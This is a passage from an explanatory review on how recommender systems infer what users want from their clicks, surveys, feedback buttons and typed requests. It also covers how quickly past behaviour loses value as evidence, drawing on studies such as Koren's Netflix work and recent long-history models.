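They also used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It doesn't record which films the site had recommended to each person, so they reconstructed the choices. They took 25 ratings from each person in a sample, treated each rating as a decision to watch that film, and simulated what a ratings-based recommender would have offered at the time. Films outside their sample of titles counted as alternatives. They then fitted the model, treated the fitted values as the truth, and simulated 50 rounds of viewing, in which their strategy gave people more enrichment than recommending by ratings or by clicks.

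This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Real people supplied the ratings, but nobody saw the recommendations, and the strategy's enrichment was calculated with the same model used to design it. Anwar and colleagues also set *f* to 1, reasoning that people use MovieLens to rate films and temptation shouldn't affect their ratings. If the platform assumed *f* = 1 for the items in the table, it would estimate the documentary's enrichment at 6.5 and the prank video's at 3.5. The order would be right, but the gap would be 3 instead of 6, and the size of the gap helps decide which video to offer.

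### Many explanations for the same act

All of these models start with a person who has a particular weakness. The main objection is that we can't tell from behaviour whether people have a weakness, or which one.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer goals from actions. It usually represents a person's goals as a reward function, which scores how much the person wants each outcome. If we don't know how well the person pursues those goals, we also have to infer a planner, the process that turns goals into acts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the same behaviour always fits many pairs of reward function and planner.

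Hanna's late nights fit equally well whether she wants to watch videos and does what is best for herself, or wants the exact opposite and always makes the worst possible choice by her own standards. Watching her in more situations wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in every one. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails too. Some badly wrong combinations of what a person wants and how she chooses are at least as simple as the true one, which has to include all of her actual biases.

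This would not matter for pure forecasting. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, points out that when two theories make all the same predictions, we can use either. But a company that wants to help Hanna needs to know which account is right, because the first calls for another video and the second for a reminder to go to bed.

Ordinary mistakes can be as misleading as the implausible case of a person who always does the opposite of what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans, machine learning researchers, describe Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. They ran two programs on her behaviour. One assumed that Alice chooses what is best for her, apart from random errors, and after six days it was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. The other allowed for the possibility that she gives too much weight to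 the present, and it never became confident that she didn't care.

When Alice finished the paper on the ninth day, the first program's estimate of how much she cared went back to roughly where it had started. The program could not represent procrastination, so it treated the whole sequence as random error.

Programs can also be wrong about what a person knows. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes the person knew this will conclude that they wanted a walk. Another program might infer from someone's repeated password resets that they enjoy resetting it, when they actually keep forgetting it.

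A wrong model of what a person wants can predict their behaviour almost as well as a correct one. In another of their examples, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on the hundredth. A program that models the person as liking boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. One that models the goal correctly could be right every time, but small errors in its model of the plan might bring it below 99%. A company that compared the two by their forecasts would then choose the wrong one.

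Research on inverse reinforcement learning most commonly assumes that people choose perfectly or that they deviate from this in one of two simple random ways (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*). All of these assumptions are much simpler than the real relation between preferences and behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the field also usually assumes that a person follows one fixed policy, so their probability of taking each action in a given situation never changes.

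The recommender models represent psychology more realistically, but they also assume that the user's tastes stay fixed. If Hanna loses interest in cookery, Agarwal and colleagues' method could wrongly count the change as evidence that the lessons were never much use to her. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that changes in what is useful to a user can confound the results, and suggest collecting data and updating the system often enough that tastes stay roughly constant in between.

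### What can narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann say that the task requires assumptions about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply these. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. We rule out the perverse Hanna because we know what people, including ourselves, are like. The recommender models include assumptions based on the same sort of knowledge, for example that a person on autopilot may not want the next video, that the pull of a moreish session fades quickly, or that people think harder when they rate.

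These assumptions are modest compared with a full theory of the mind, and partial theories have worked before. Kleinberg et al. give the example of search engines. People tend to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down, a bias researchers measured with eye tracking. Search engines could then improve their rankings by discounting clicks on high-ranked results, without anything close to a complete account of what the searcher was thinking.

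A company can also compare clicks with more deliberate behaviour. Clicking is fairly automatic, while reading an article to the end or writing a comment takes more thought. If one kind of post gets many clicks but few people finish it, the company has reason to doubt that the clicks show what people want. Clicks need less correction when they agree with more deliberate acts.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* suggests some further signals. A platform could count its daily visitors as well as how long they stay. If a change makes sessions longer but fewer people come, the new content is probably moreish. The platform could also suggest a break in the middle of a session. People who still want more will carry on afterwards, so if many left, that would mean many had been staying on impulse. Or it could turn on autoplay and compare the effects on different kinds of content. If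 viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two.

Each of these tests could distinguish between the two five-video sessions that look identical in Hanna's log. When *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.75, she spends three of the five videos wishing she had stopped, so a break would often end the session. When the two values are swapped, she spends only one video that way. The tests still depend on an assumption about how a break or autoplay affects people, and the paper says that the data alone cannot justify the tests' conclusions.

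Such evidence tends to show the direction of an error more clearly than its size. Giving more weight to comments than to clicks might reduce the influence of automatic choices, but comments are partly automatic too. To estimate what people would do with no automatic response, a company has to extrapolate beyond anything it has observed, and Kleinberg et al. say this requires a kind of mathematical model that psychology mostly lacks. Correcting for one bias can also leave another in place. Kleinberg et al. note that people explore too little, so their past choices understate how much they like variety, and a system built to correct for temptation would not address that.

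Anwar and colleagues would accept an uncertain answer. A pantry that kept ordering vegetables but treated the Doritos as ambiguous would be an improvement, even if it never determined how many bags its owner really wanted. They suggest leaving part of the decision to the user, who could choose at the outset between their system and one based on engagement. They expect the deliberate self to make that choice and to prefer their system. The user would then decide in a calmer moment, but the suggestion assumes that the calmer self is the one to serve. Armstrong and Mindermann say that this kind of assumption cannot be inferred from behaviour.

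A company can check the size of these effects if it knows both what people did and what they wanted, at least for some of them. Kleinberg et al. think a small sample could be enough, because software can apply what it learns to similar people and content. If surveys showed that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less, the pantry could use different rules for each group. An audit of Facebook used a survey to compare the posts people said they wanted with the ones they got. A company using the models still has to survey some people, though fewer than it would without them.

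## The case for asking people what they want

Suppose Hanna stops watching running videos in October. She may have lost interest, or she may not want to see them while her knee heals. A system with only her viewing record might take months to find out, whereas Hanna could explain in a sentence. She could also give an end date and an exception, such as "no running videos until March, except ones about physiotherapy". Teaching a feed the exception by clicking would take a long time, and no pattern of clicks could convey the date.

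People who favour asking users what they want think the answers should correct what a system infers from behaviour, and some think the answers should take priority. Lazar and colleagues argue that behaviour shows only what people choose among the options they notice, which can be far from what they would want on reflection. Many people complain about the heated tone of online debate and still click on posts that outrage them. They may underestimate how much this harms them over time, or see no better alternative. Other wants never show up in clicks. Someone may want public debate that helps a democracy make decisions, but they can't choose that by clicking on any single post.

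Companies have seen the same gap. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they later say they don't like them. The remark appears in a review by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. The review grew out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms.

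### Surveying a few people and predicting the rest

People don't want to rate every video they watch, so companies ask about a small random sample of viewings and train a model on the answers to estimate what people would have said about the rest. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys.

YouTube surveys viewers about their satisfaction but does not say how many answer. Todd Beaupré, a director at the company, said in 2025 that it looks beyond what viewers do to "how do they feel about the time they're spending", Search Engine Journal reported. YouTube also learned from surveys that people see the same recommendation too often, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, and it has tested limits on repeats. In March 2026 it began asking viewers how much a video feels like "AI slop", according to Digital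 Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop* (2026). Viewing time would be a poor substitute for that question, since people may watch a video to the end to work out whether it is fake.

Meta asks randomly chosen users of Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale of 1 to 5. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company weights the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied, and sorts them into matches and non-matches. It then trains a small model to predict the answer, partly from the main system's predictions of what the user will do. If people often watch pranks to the end and then say that pranks don't interest them, the model can learn to give long viewing less weight for pranks. Meta adds the model's estimate as a term in the ranking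 score and also uses it to help find candidate videos.

Meta previously used rules of thumb to guess people's interests. When those rules marked a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that users called a match, up from 45.4%, and its accuracy was 71.5%, up from 59.5%. These figures imply that users called about 39% of the videos a match. Always guessing "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's old rules.

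In a test with more than 10 million users, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.84%. Total engagement also rose, by 5.2%.

The wording of the question matters a great deal. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared three questions on a social media platform in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The first was about interests, the second was "Was this video worth your time?", and the third was about how likely the user was to return for more posts like this one. Without any survey answers, their model predicted with 78% accuracy whether someone would come back the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while the other two answers made no significant difference.

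Bakhshi and colleagues then used predicted answers to the third question in the platform's ranking. A video gets a fixed boost if the estimated probability of a favourable answer is above 0.76, and a penalty if it is below 0.38. The system makes no adjustment between these thresholds because its estimates are uncertain there. Over 14 days, "Not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and sessions per user rose by 0.03%. But the team set the lower threshold so that about 60% of the penalties would be right, which means that about 40% would fall on videos the user would have answered favourably about.

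Asking people whether they will come back is a way to forecast engagement. The question about whether a video was worth their time is closer to a considered preference, even though the answers didn't help predict the next day's visits. A company that chooses its survey question by how well it predicts return visits could end up measuring engagement again instead of what people want.

### What a "See less often" button shows

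Surveys interrupt people, but they can use a feedback button whenever they want. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) uses such a button to estimate how much other actions show about what people value. Its method offers a way to weight those actions without choosing each weight by hand.

"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" studied Twitter notifications that recommended a tweet. Users could press "See less often", and the model assumes that nobody presses it on a notification they value. The paper calls the button an anchor because the meaning of every other action depends on it. The model also assumes that users value half of all notifications.

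Suppose, using invented numbers, that users value half of all notifications. They reply to 6% of all notifications but to only 2% of those they reject with the button. If people who press the button otherwise behave like everyone else who doesn't value a notification, the reply rate for unvalued notifications is 2%. The rate for valued ones must then be 10% to give an average of 6%. The likelihood ratio is 10/2 = 5, so a reply raises the probability that the user values the notification from 50% to 83%.

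Clicks were a problem because they could count as evidence against value. Suppose users click on 20% of all notifications but on 30% of those they reject. The same calculation gives a click rate of 10% for valued notifications, so a click lowers the probability of value from 50% to 25%. Something similar happened with the real data, where one version of the model gave a probability of value of 32% after a click and 25% after watching a video.

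The explanation was that people often open a notification to see what it is before they reject it. When Milli and colleagues included this in the model, the estimates became more plausible: 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video, 84% after following a link and 93% after a reply. Engineers can also refit the model as habits or features change. For example, a view presumably became weaker evidence when Twitter made videos play automatically.

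The correction needed an estimate of how often people click on notifications they don't value. Milli and colleagues estimated this from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, assuming that nobody valued them. They call the approach a rough heuristic. The figure for replies is also suspiciously high, given that people sometimes reply in anger. Someone who enjoys a quarrel may never press "See less often", and the model would count the quarrel as valuable. Milli and colleagues suggest checking the estimates against surveys but did not do so.

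The "like" button was not used as the anchor because a like doesn't always mean that someone wants more of the same. Some people like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. Meta has found that Facebook users sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer similar posts, perhaps because they want to support a friend without reading more about the friend's hobby.

### Requests in plain language

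A button can say "less of this" but not why. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people type what they want, such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine", and add the request to the usual ranking formula:

score = usual score + *w* × fit with the request

The usual score is a weighted sum of predicted actions, and *w* sets how much the request counts. A request can apply once or be a standing rule with conditions, such as no political content after 8 pm.

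A large language model could judge how well each item fits a user's request, but a big platform may have billions of items and would need a separate judgement for each. Carroll and colleagues therefore built a faster system, using films as the items. One language model wrote requests that MovieLens users might make, and another scored how well randomly chosen films met them. They used 220,000 of these examples to train the system to turn each request and each film into a list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results approximates the language model's score. The system computes the films' lists in advance, so each new request needs only one pass through a language model.

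The approximation is good but not exact. For "Movies with a green ogre", the system listed two *Shrek* films first, then *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

Combining the two scores directly worked poorly, so Carroll and colleagues ranked all the films twice, once by the user's history and once by the request, and combined the ranks. They set *w*, the weight on the request, to 0.995. If the two weights add up to 1, a film ranked 10th for the request and 5,000th for the history scores 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 5,000 = 34.95. A film ranked 60th for the request and 50th for the history scores 59.95. Lower is better, so the first film ranks higher. With equal weights, the films would score 2,505 and 55, and the second would rank higher.

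Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, tested the system. They spent eight minutes looking for films using filters for genre and decade, and another eight using the same filters plus written requests. The order varied between participants, and both versions started from recommendations based on each participant's Letterboxd ratings.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
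|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Share of films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Share of films already watched | 15% | 5% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" were not statistically significant, but the others were. The drop in films people had already seen illustrates a limit of relying on past behaviour, because a film that someone has watched and loved fits their history but may be useless as a recommendation.

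This was a small study of film enthusiasts, some of them personal contacts of the researchers, and nobody used the system for longer than eight minutes. It didn't test how to balance requests against history, because the value of *w* put almost all the weight on the request. It also couldn't show whether participants were glad of the films they found, because they didn't watch any of those films during the study.

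### Who answers, and what they say

The practical objection to asking people what they want is that most don't say. Most platforms at the workshop reported that, apart from following accounts, a few percent of users at most adjust their feeds with the available controls. Many users don't know what controls they have. In a survey for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), nearly half of respondents were unaware of the "Not interested" button, which was the most effective way to remove a topic from the homepage in the study's tests. None of the methods tested significantly reduced the topic among the recommendations shown beside a video, so even users who find the button may conclude that it doesn't work.

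Leaving a setting alone is also weak evidence that someone is satisfied with it, so a setting counts as a stated preference only if the person chose it. When people had to opt in to hiding the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, according to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. When the company hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden.

Users who do speak up may have motives other than saying what they want to see. Some Twitter users reported posts to help their own account or cause. Random surveys are less open to this because users can't choose when to receive one, but people can still decline to answer. Companies can correct for recorded differences between those who answer and those who don't, such as age, region and activity, but not for unrecorded ones, such as being fed up with the platform.

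Even a well-trained model predicts individual answers poorly. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Squaring that gives 0.04, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Such predictions can still improve a ranking across millions of users, but it would be a mistake to treat the prediction for Hanna as her own answer.

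People also tend to rate generously. Several practitioners said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" turned out to be an easy standard to meet. YouTube responded by making most of the options superlative, up to "absolutely outstanding". People can also answer "Do you like this post?" quite differently from a question about whether it is good for the world. A company can exploit this by trying out questions until the answers to one support a change it already wants to make.

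Even if few people say what they want, supporters of asking can fairly argue that those answers can improve recommendations for everyone. Facebook users left negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when the company used signals such as clicks on the small X on each post to predict dislikes, ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Better design can also get more people to respond, and one platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold. Typed requests might help more people say what they want, though practitioners doubted that users who ignore a button would write a full sentence.

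### Films that people mean to watch

A deeper objection is that people, when asked what they want, describe the person they would like to be. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, tested something close to this with records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted. They could keep three at a time for as long as they liked without a late fee. Whenever they returned one, Quickflix sent the next available film on the list. Customers therefore chose their rentals days or weeks ahead but decided on the night which one to watch.

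To measure how worthy each film was, Milkman and colleagues had 145 people rate films on how much one "should" watch them, for long-term benefit, and how much one would "want" to watch them, for immediate pleasure. Each film's score was its "should" rating minus its "want" rating. They had ratings for 500 of Quickflix's films and estimated the rest from features such as genre and age.

The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006. The same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about 17% longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, a difference of roughly a day and a half. Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film before the first 13.3% of the time when the first was the worthier of the two, and 11.3% of the time when it was the less worthy.

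One reading of the study is that people's lists are too high-minded, and that a service that trusted them would supply documentaries that nobody felt like watching. But the study can equally be read as a warning about relying on behaviour. If customers made their lists calmly and then gave in to temptation on the night, the order in which they watched is a less reliable guide to their considered preferences than the lists are. The same problem arises with Hanna's choices at noon and at midnight.

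Customers' behaviour as they gained experience favours the second reading. They became less inclined to put off worthy films, but they didn't rent fewer of them. If the lists had been pretence, we would expect customers to drop the documentaries rather than watch them sooner. Milkman and colleagues also asked 121 people who had rented DVDs why they returned a worthy film after a more tempting one. About 65% said the other film was more appealing at the time. Another 31% said they were keeping the worthy film until they were in the mood for it, in which case their plans and behaviour may not have conflicted.

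The gap is also small. Even when the worthier film came first, customers returned about 87% of pairs in the order they had rented them. The true effect is probably larger, because some customers had already watched the first film when the second arrived and had no chance to switch. Returns are also an imperfect record of viewing, since customers can send films back unwatched. Survey answers could be more aspirational than these rental lists, because a film on the list would take up one of three places at home, while a survey answer has no such consequence.

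### Statements go out of date too

The rental records contain weak evidence that customers lose interest in films they planned to watch. Other things being equal, customers kept a film about 2% longer for every extra 100 days it had spent on their list. However, films that wait a long time may also be ones they were never keen on.

Standing instructions can be worse, because they stay in effect after the person forgets them. Someone who bans war films after a bad week may never learn what the ban has hidden. Outdated statements in an assistant's memory cause similar problems. Meta's daily surveys keep its general model up to date, but most users will not have answered one recently, so Meta can't use the surveys to tell when a particular person has changed their mind.

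The obvious remedy is to record when people said what they wanted and to ask again when there is reason to doubt it. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) argue in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that a good recommender generally has to reduce its uncertainty actively, by trying things out or by asking. Behaviour can help it decide when to ask. If Hanna has asked to see no running videos until March and then searches for marathon training plans in January, the search does not cancel her request, but that would be a good time to ask whether she still means it.

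## How fast past behaviour goes out of date in recommender systems

To decide when to ask again, a system needs an estimate of how quickly an old record loses its value. A simple model provides one. Suppose that a person either wants something or doesn't, and that each month there is a probability *h* that this flips, in whichever direction. The system's confidence that Hanna wants running shoes today is *p*. She will want them next month if she wants them now and goes on wanting them, which has probability *p*(1 − *h*), or if she doesn't want them now but starts to, which has probability (1 − *p*)*h*. Adding the two and rearranging gives:

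confidence after one month = 1/2 + (*p* − 1/2)(1 − 2*h*)

Each further month multiplies the distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2*h* again, so:

confidence after *t* months = 1/2 + (*p* − 1/2)(1 − 2*h*)^*t*

Hanna's visit to a page of running shoes raised the probability that she wanted some from 50% to 90%. If *h*, the monthly chance that she switches between wanting and not wanting them, is 0.05, and there is no new evidence, the probability falls to about 61% after 12 months and 53% after 24. The visit had a likelihood ratio of 9 on the day, but only about 1.6 as evidence of what she wants a year later. The gap between the probability and 50% halves about every 6.6 months, which is the half-life of the evidence.

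Confidence moves towards 50% here only because wants start and stop equally often. At any given time, most people don't want running shoes. If someone who wants them has a 9% chance of stopping each month and someone who doesn't has a 1% chance of starting, then in the long run 10% of people want them. As the evidence about Hanna ages, the probability that she wants them falls from 90% towards that same 10% instead of 50%, and reaches about 33% after a year.

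### Cots and favourite bands

The model assumes that wants change at a steady rate, and many don't. Hanna stopped wanting a cot when she bought one, so the right level of confidence fell from high to almost zero in a day, which no value of *h* can fit. But her love of a band may last for decades. With *h* at 0.001, confidence of 90% is still 88% after two years.

A common way to deal with staleness is exponential decay, which reduces the weight of every act by the same fraction each day:

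weight = 2^(−age / half-life)

Exponential decay suits wants that change at a constant rate, but someone has to choose the half-life, and no single half-life works for both cots and records. Suppose Hanna buys a cot and a record by a band she likes from a shop that uses a half-life of 30 days. A week later, the cot purchase still has 85% of its weight, so the shop keeps showing her cots. After 14 months, both purchases have almost no weight. With a half-life of three years, both would still have 76% of their weight after 14 months, so the shop would keep recommending the band's records, but also cots.

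Part of the trouble is that the shop counts the purchase as a sign that she wants more cots. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Temporal Positive and Negative Excitation for Sequential Recommendation*, let past acts count against an item as well as for it. They adapt the Hawkes process, which Agarwal and colleagues used to model return visits:

interest in an item = basic interest + sum of boosts − sum of reductions

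The size of each boost or reduction depends on how long ago the person acted. In the paper's example, someone who buys a Canon camera becomes more likely to buy a lens and, for a while, less likely to buy a Nikon camera. Hanna's cot would raise her predicted interest in mattresses and lower her predicted interest in other cots. The model treats products as complements if people buy them together or they share a brand, and as substitutes if people view them together or they have similar prices within a category. It predicted people's next items better than earlier models on three real datasets.

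*ClawRec* gives each of a user's tasks a status, starting with "active". A task becomes "cooling" when no new action has supported it for some time, or when recent actions suggest that it is nearly finished. The system then treats it only as weak background. A task expires when its support has faded too far or newer actions contradict it, and the system ignores it unless fresh evidence revives it. Repeated negative feedback suppresses a task whatever its age. The scoring guide mentions completed tasks, but the system has no separate status for them, so a completed task such as buying a cot would have to pass through "cooling" or expire.

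When *ClawRec* ran without this forgetting, its score for keeping current needs apart from old ones fell from 4.29 to 3.58 out of 5, and its score for ranking recommendations fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Its score for recording lasting preferences rose slightly, from 3.98 to 4.03, so forgetting may also discard a little useful information. An AI judge gave all these scores, and the 89 test users were simulated. Their lives were a series of separate tasks, which suits a system that retires tasks one by one. Another agent, which kept summaries of past events, scored 4.20 for keeping needs apart, almost as high as the full *ClawRec*.

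### What Netflix ratings showed about simple decay

In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) tested giving older ratings exponentially less weight when predicting new ones. The data were more than 100 million ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between 1999 and 2005. Koren tried many decay rates in two kinds of model. Predictions improved as the decay slowed and were best with no decay.

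Customers' tastes changed over those years, but many of their old preferences lasted. Old ratings also contain information about the films themselves. If thousands of people rated the same two films highly in 2001, the films probably appeal to similar people, which helps to predict what other customers will think of them years later. Giving ratings less weight as they age loses this information along with the outdated tastes.

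Koren therefore kept all the ratings and modelled the changes. The starting point is a baseline that ignores the match between a customer and a film. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, people rate *Titanic* 0.5 above average, and Joe rates films 0.3 below average, the baseline for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. The version that changes over time, in slightly simplified notation, is:

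baseline on day *t* = *μ* + *F* + *F*(period) + *C* + *α* × dev(*t*) + *C*(day)

- *μ* is the average of all ratings.
- *F* is the film's usual distance from that average, and *F*(period) is an adjustment for the ten-week period that contains day *t*.
- *C* is the customer's usual distance from the average.
- *α* × dev(*t*) is the customer's gradual drift. To get dev(*t*), Koren counts the days between *t* and the customer's average rating date, raises the number to the power 0.4, and makes it negative for earlier dates.
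- *C*(day) is an adjustment for that customer on that single day.

Suppose Joe is becoming more critical and his *α* is −0.02. A thousand days after his average rating date, dev(*t*) is about 16, so his drift is about −0.3. Ignoring the other adjustments, this lowers the baseline for *Titanic* from 3.9 to 3.6.

The table gives the typical error of these baselines in stars, with large errors counting for more.

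| What can change over time | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Films | 0.9771 |
| Films, and customers gradually | 0.9731 |
| Films, and customers both gradually and by the day | 0.9605 |

Adding single-day effects reduced the error about three times as much as adding gradual drift had. Koren suggests these effects may reflect a customer's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or a different member of the household using the account. Modelling these short-lived effects separately keeps them from distorting the estimate of the customer's lasting taste.

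The full model also describes customers and films along dimensions such as comedy versus drama, and lets a customer's position on each dimension change over time in the same ways. With 200 dimensions, its error was 0.8799, compared with 0.8911 for the same model without changes over time. With only 10 dimensions, it was still more accurate than a simpler model that ignored time and used 200.

Decay did help in one of Koren's other models, which predicts a rating from the customer's ratings of related films. Koren multiplied the influence of each old rating by e^(−*β*Δ*t*), where Δ*t* is the time between that rating and the one being predicted, and the model learns a separate *β* for each customer. This decay and the changing baseline together cut the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885. A customer with fast-changing tastes has a high *β*, so old ratings count for little in predicting what that customer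 likes now. The model still used every old rating to learn which films are related.

### How much data to train on

Koren predicted the star ratings people would give. Verachtert, Michiels and Goethals (2022), in *Are We Forgetting Something?*, studied how to predict what people will look at next, using data from two news sites and three shops. Instead of decay, they used a training window, which keeps only data from after a certain date, and they tuned its length for each method and site.

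The table shows results for a standard method that recommends items similar to those in the user's history. A score of 100 would mean the item the user viewed next was always first in the list, and a score of 0 would mean it was never in the top ten.

| Data | Best window | Score with all data | Score with best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| News site (private data) | 2 hours | 1.27 | 4.91 |
| Adressa (news) | 5 hours | 0.44 | 5.40 |
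| Yoochoose (shop) | 9.5 days | 16.50 | 17.84 |
| Shop (private data) | 37 days | 6.42 | 6.43 |
| CosmeticsShop | 99 days | 4.89 | 4.90 |

The window made a very large difference for news, even though the full data covered only a week, but almost none for two of the shops. On three of the four sites where the team tested it, a neural network that reads a user's actions in order did worse with its chosen window than with all the data, possibly because there was only time to try a few settings when tuning it.

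Verachtert and colleagues also tested shorter windows on real visitors to two news sites, using lists of popular articles. On one site, basing the list on the past hour instead of the past three increased clicks on it by 7%. On the other, a two-hour window beat windows of six and ten hours by 7% to 8%.

These windows measure how fast articles and products go out of date, not how fast people's interests change. They limit the data the system uses to learn which items are popular or similar, but it still uses a person's whole history when it makes a prediction. For example, a reader may follow local politics for twenty years, even though each article about it is out of date by the evening.

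The same study also tested giving less weight to the older actions in each user's own history when making a prediction. With all the training data, this raised the score of the method in the table from 6.42 to 8.50 on the private shop data and from 4.89 to 6.44 on CosmeticsShop, and it also improved the score on the other three sites. For all three shops, the most accurate method in the study used only the last item the user had viewed.

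This seems to contradict Koren because Koren predicted ratings, while this study predicted which item a person would look at next. Someone looking at a lamp will quite likely look at another lamp next, whatever they bought last year. A rating depends more on tastes that took years to show.

### Histories of 100,000 acts

Newer systems mostly learn from data how much each past action matters, instead of using a decay rate or window set by hand. They do this with sequence models, which process a user's actions in order. Many of these models use attention, which gives each past action a weight that depends on the item being scored. Hanna's old album plays can then count heavily when the system scores a new album and hardly at all when it scores a lamp.

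Using a long history takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 candidate items and 100,000 past actions, the system has to make 100 million comparisons for a single request. For a long time, companies dropped older actions, but in 2025 and 2026 several found ways to keep them.

*MUSE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, searches a user's history to choose advertisements. For each advertisement, the system finds the 50 past actions whose products have the most similar pictures and text, however old those actions are, and passes them to a second model for closer analysis. Searching 100,000 past actions instead of 5,000 raised ranking accuracy by 0.38%. In a live test, clicks per advertisement shown rose by 12.6%, but the new system also made much more use of pictures and text than the old one, so longer histories probably account for only part of the rise.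 A drawback of searching by similarity is that an advertisement for a cot will bring up a user's old cot searches, and the second model has to learn when they no longer matter.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, narrows down each user's history before considering which videos to recommend. *ECHO* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to choose 10,000 of a user's 100,000 past actions by imitating a larger model that reads the whole history. For each video it considers, the system then picks the 100 most relevant of those 10,000. This increased the time people spent in the app by 0.24%, and in a lighter version by 0.37%.

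Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, keeps separate long-term and short-term profiles. Its system, described in *SequenceO1* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), reads a user's latest 10,000 actions directly and compresses up to 100,000 into a fixed-size summary. In offline tests with a simpler model, extending the history from the latest 512 actions to as many as 100,000 raised accuracy by 1.29% in predicting whether someone would finish a video. The summary kept 83% of that gain with a small fraction of the computation.

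In a month-long live test on Douyin, viewing time rose by 1.5%, finished videos by 2.3% and likes by 2.4%, while dislikes fell by 7.0%. The comparison system already used a cruder summary of users' long-term behaviour, so these figures measure only the benefit of using that behaviour better.

Recent actions predict the next one so well that a model may learn little from older ones. *ChronicleRec* (2026), an advertising system, hides recent stretches of history from parts of the model during training. Those parts have to rely on older behaviour, which pushes them to learn longer-lasting interests. The system produced significant gains in a seven-day live test.

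These results suggest that old behaviour keeps some value as evidence, but 100,000 acts may not go back very far. Guan and colleagues say that a Douyin user can easily reach that number in a year, and Li and colleagues say that active Kuaishou users can reach 10,000 in a month. For such users, the "short-term" profile covers about a month and the "long-term" one about a year, so the experiments provide little evidence about the value of what someone watched five years ago.

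Outside researchers can't easily check how fast past behaviour goes out of date, because public data sets record too few actions per user. *GEMs* (2026) reports an average of about 8 actions per user in a widely used set of Amazon reviews, and around 500 for most users in a public Taobao data set.

### The next click and what the user values

Companies and researchers usually choose a decay rate for past behaviour, or train a model to learn its own weights, based on how well the result predicts what people do next. The rate or weights that predict behaviour best may not best reflect what people value.

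Suppose Hanna watches cookery lessons on 70 of 100 evenings and pranks on the other 30. She watches pranks in runs, when she is tired or busy at work, so she switches between the two only 12 times. A system that recommends whatever she watched the evening before matches her choice on about 88 evenings. A system that uses the whole period recommends cookery every time and matches her choice on 70. A test that counts these matches favours the first system. But if Hanna regrets the prank evenings and would rather have watched a lesson, the second system made the right recommendation on all 100.

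If Hanna instead enjoys both, and what she wants does change every few weeks, the short memory is better for her as well as more accurate. Her log is the same in either case, so no test that uses only the log can show which memory serves her better. A long memory can be the worse choice. For example, if Hanna's knee operation has ended her interest in running, a system that goes by the past year will keep offering her marathons.

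The argument for favouring recent behaviour is that a system which ignores it will be slow to notice real changes, and that a person's latest choices are often the best informed. But Koren's single-day effects suggest that recent behaviour can also mislead. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the pull of a tempting session fades faster than that of a useful one. If they are right, a short half-life will tend to give impulses too much weight.

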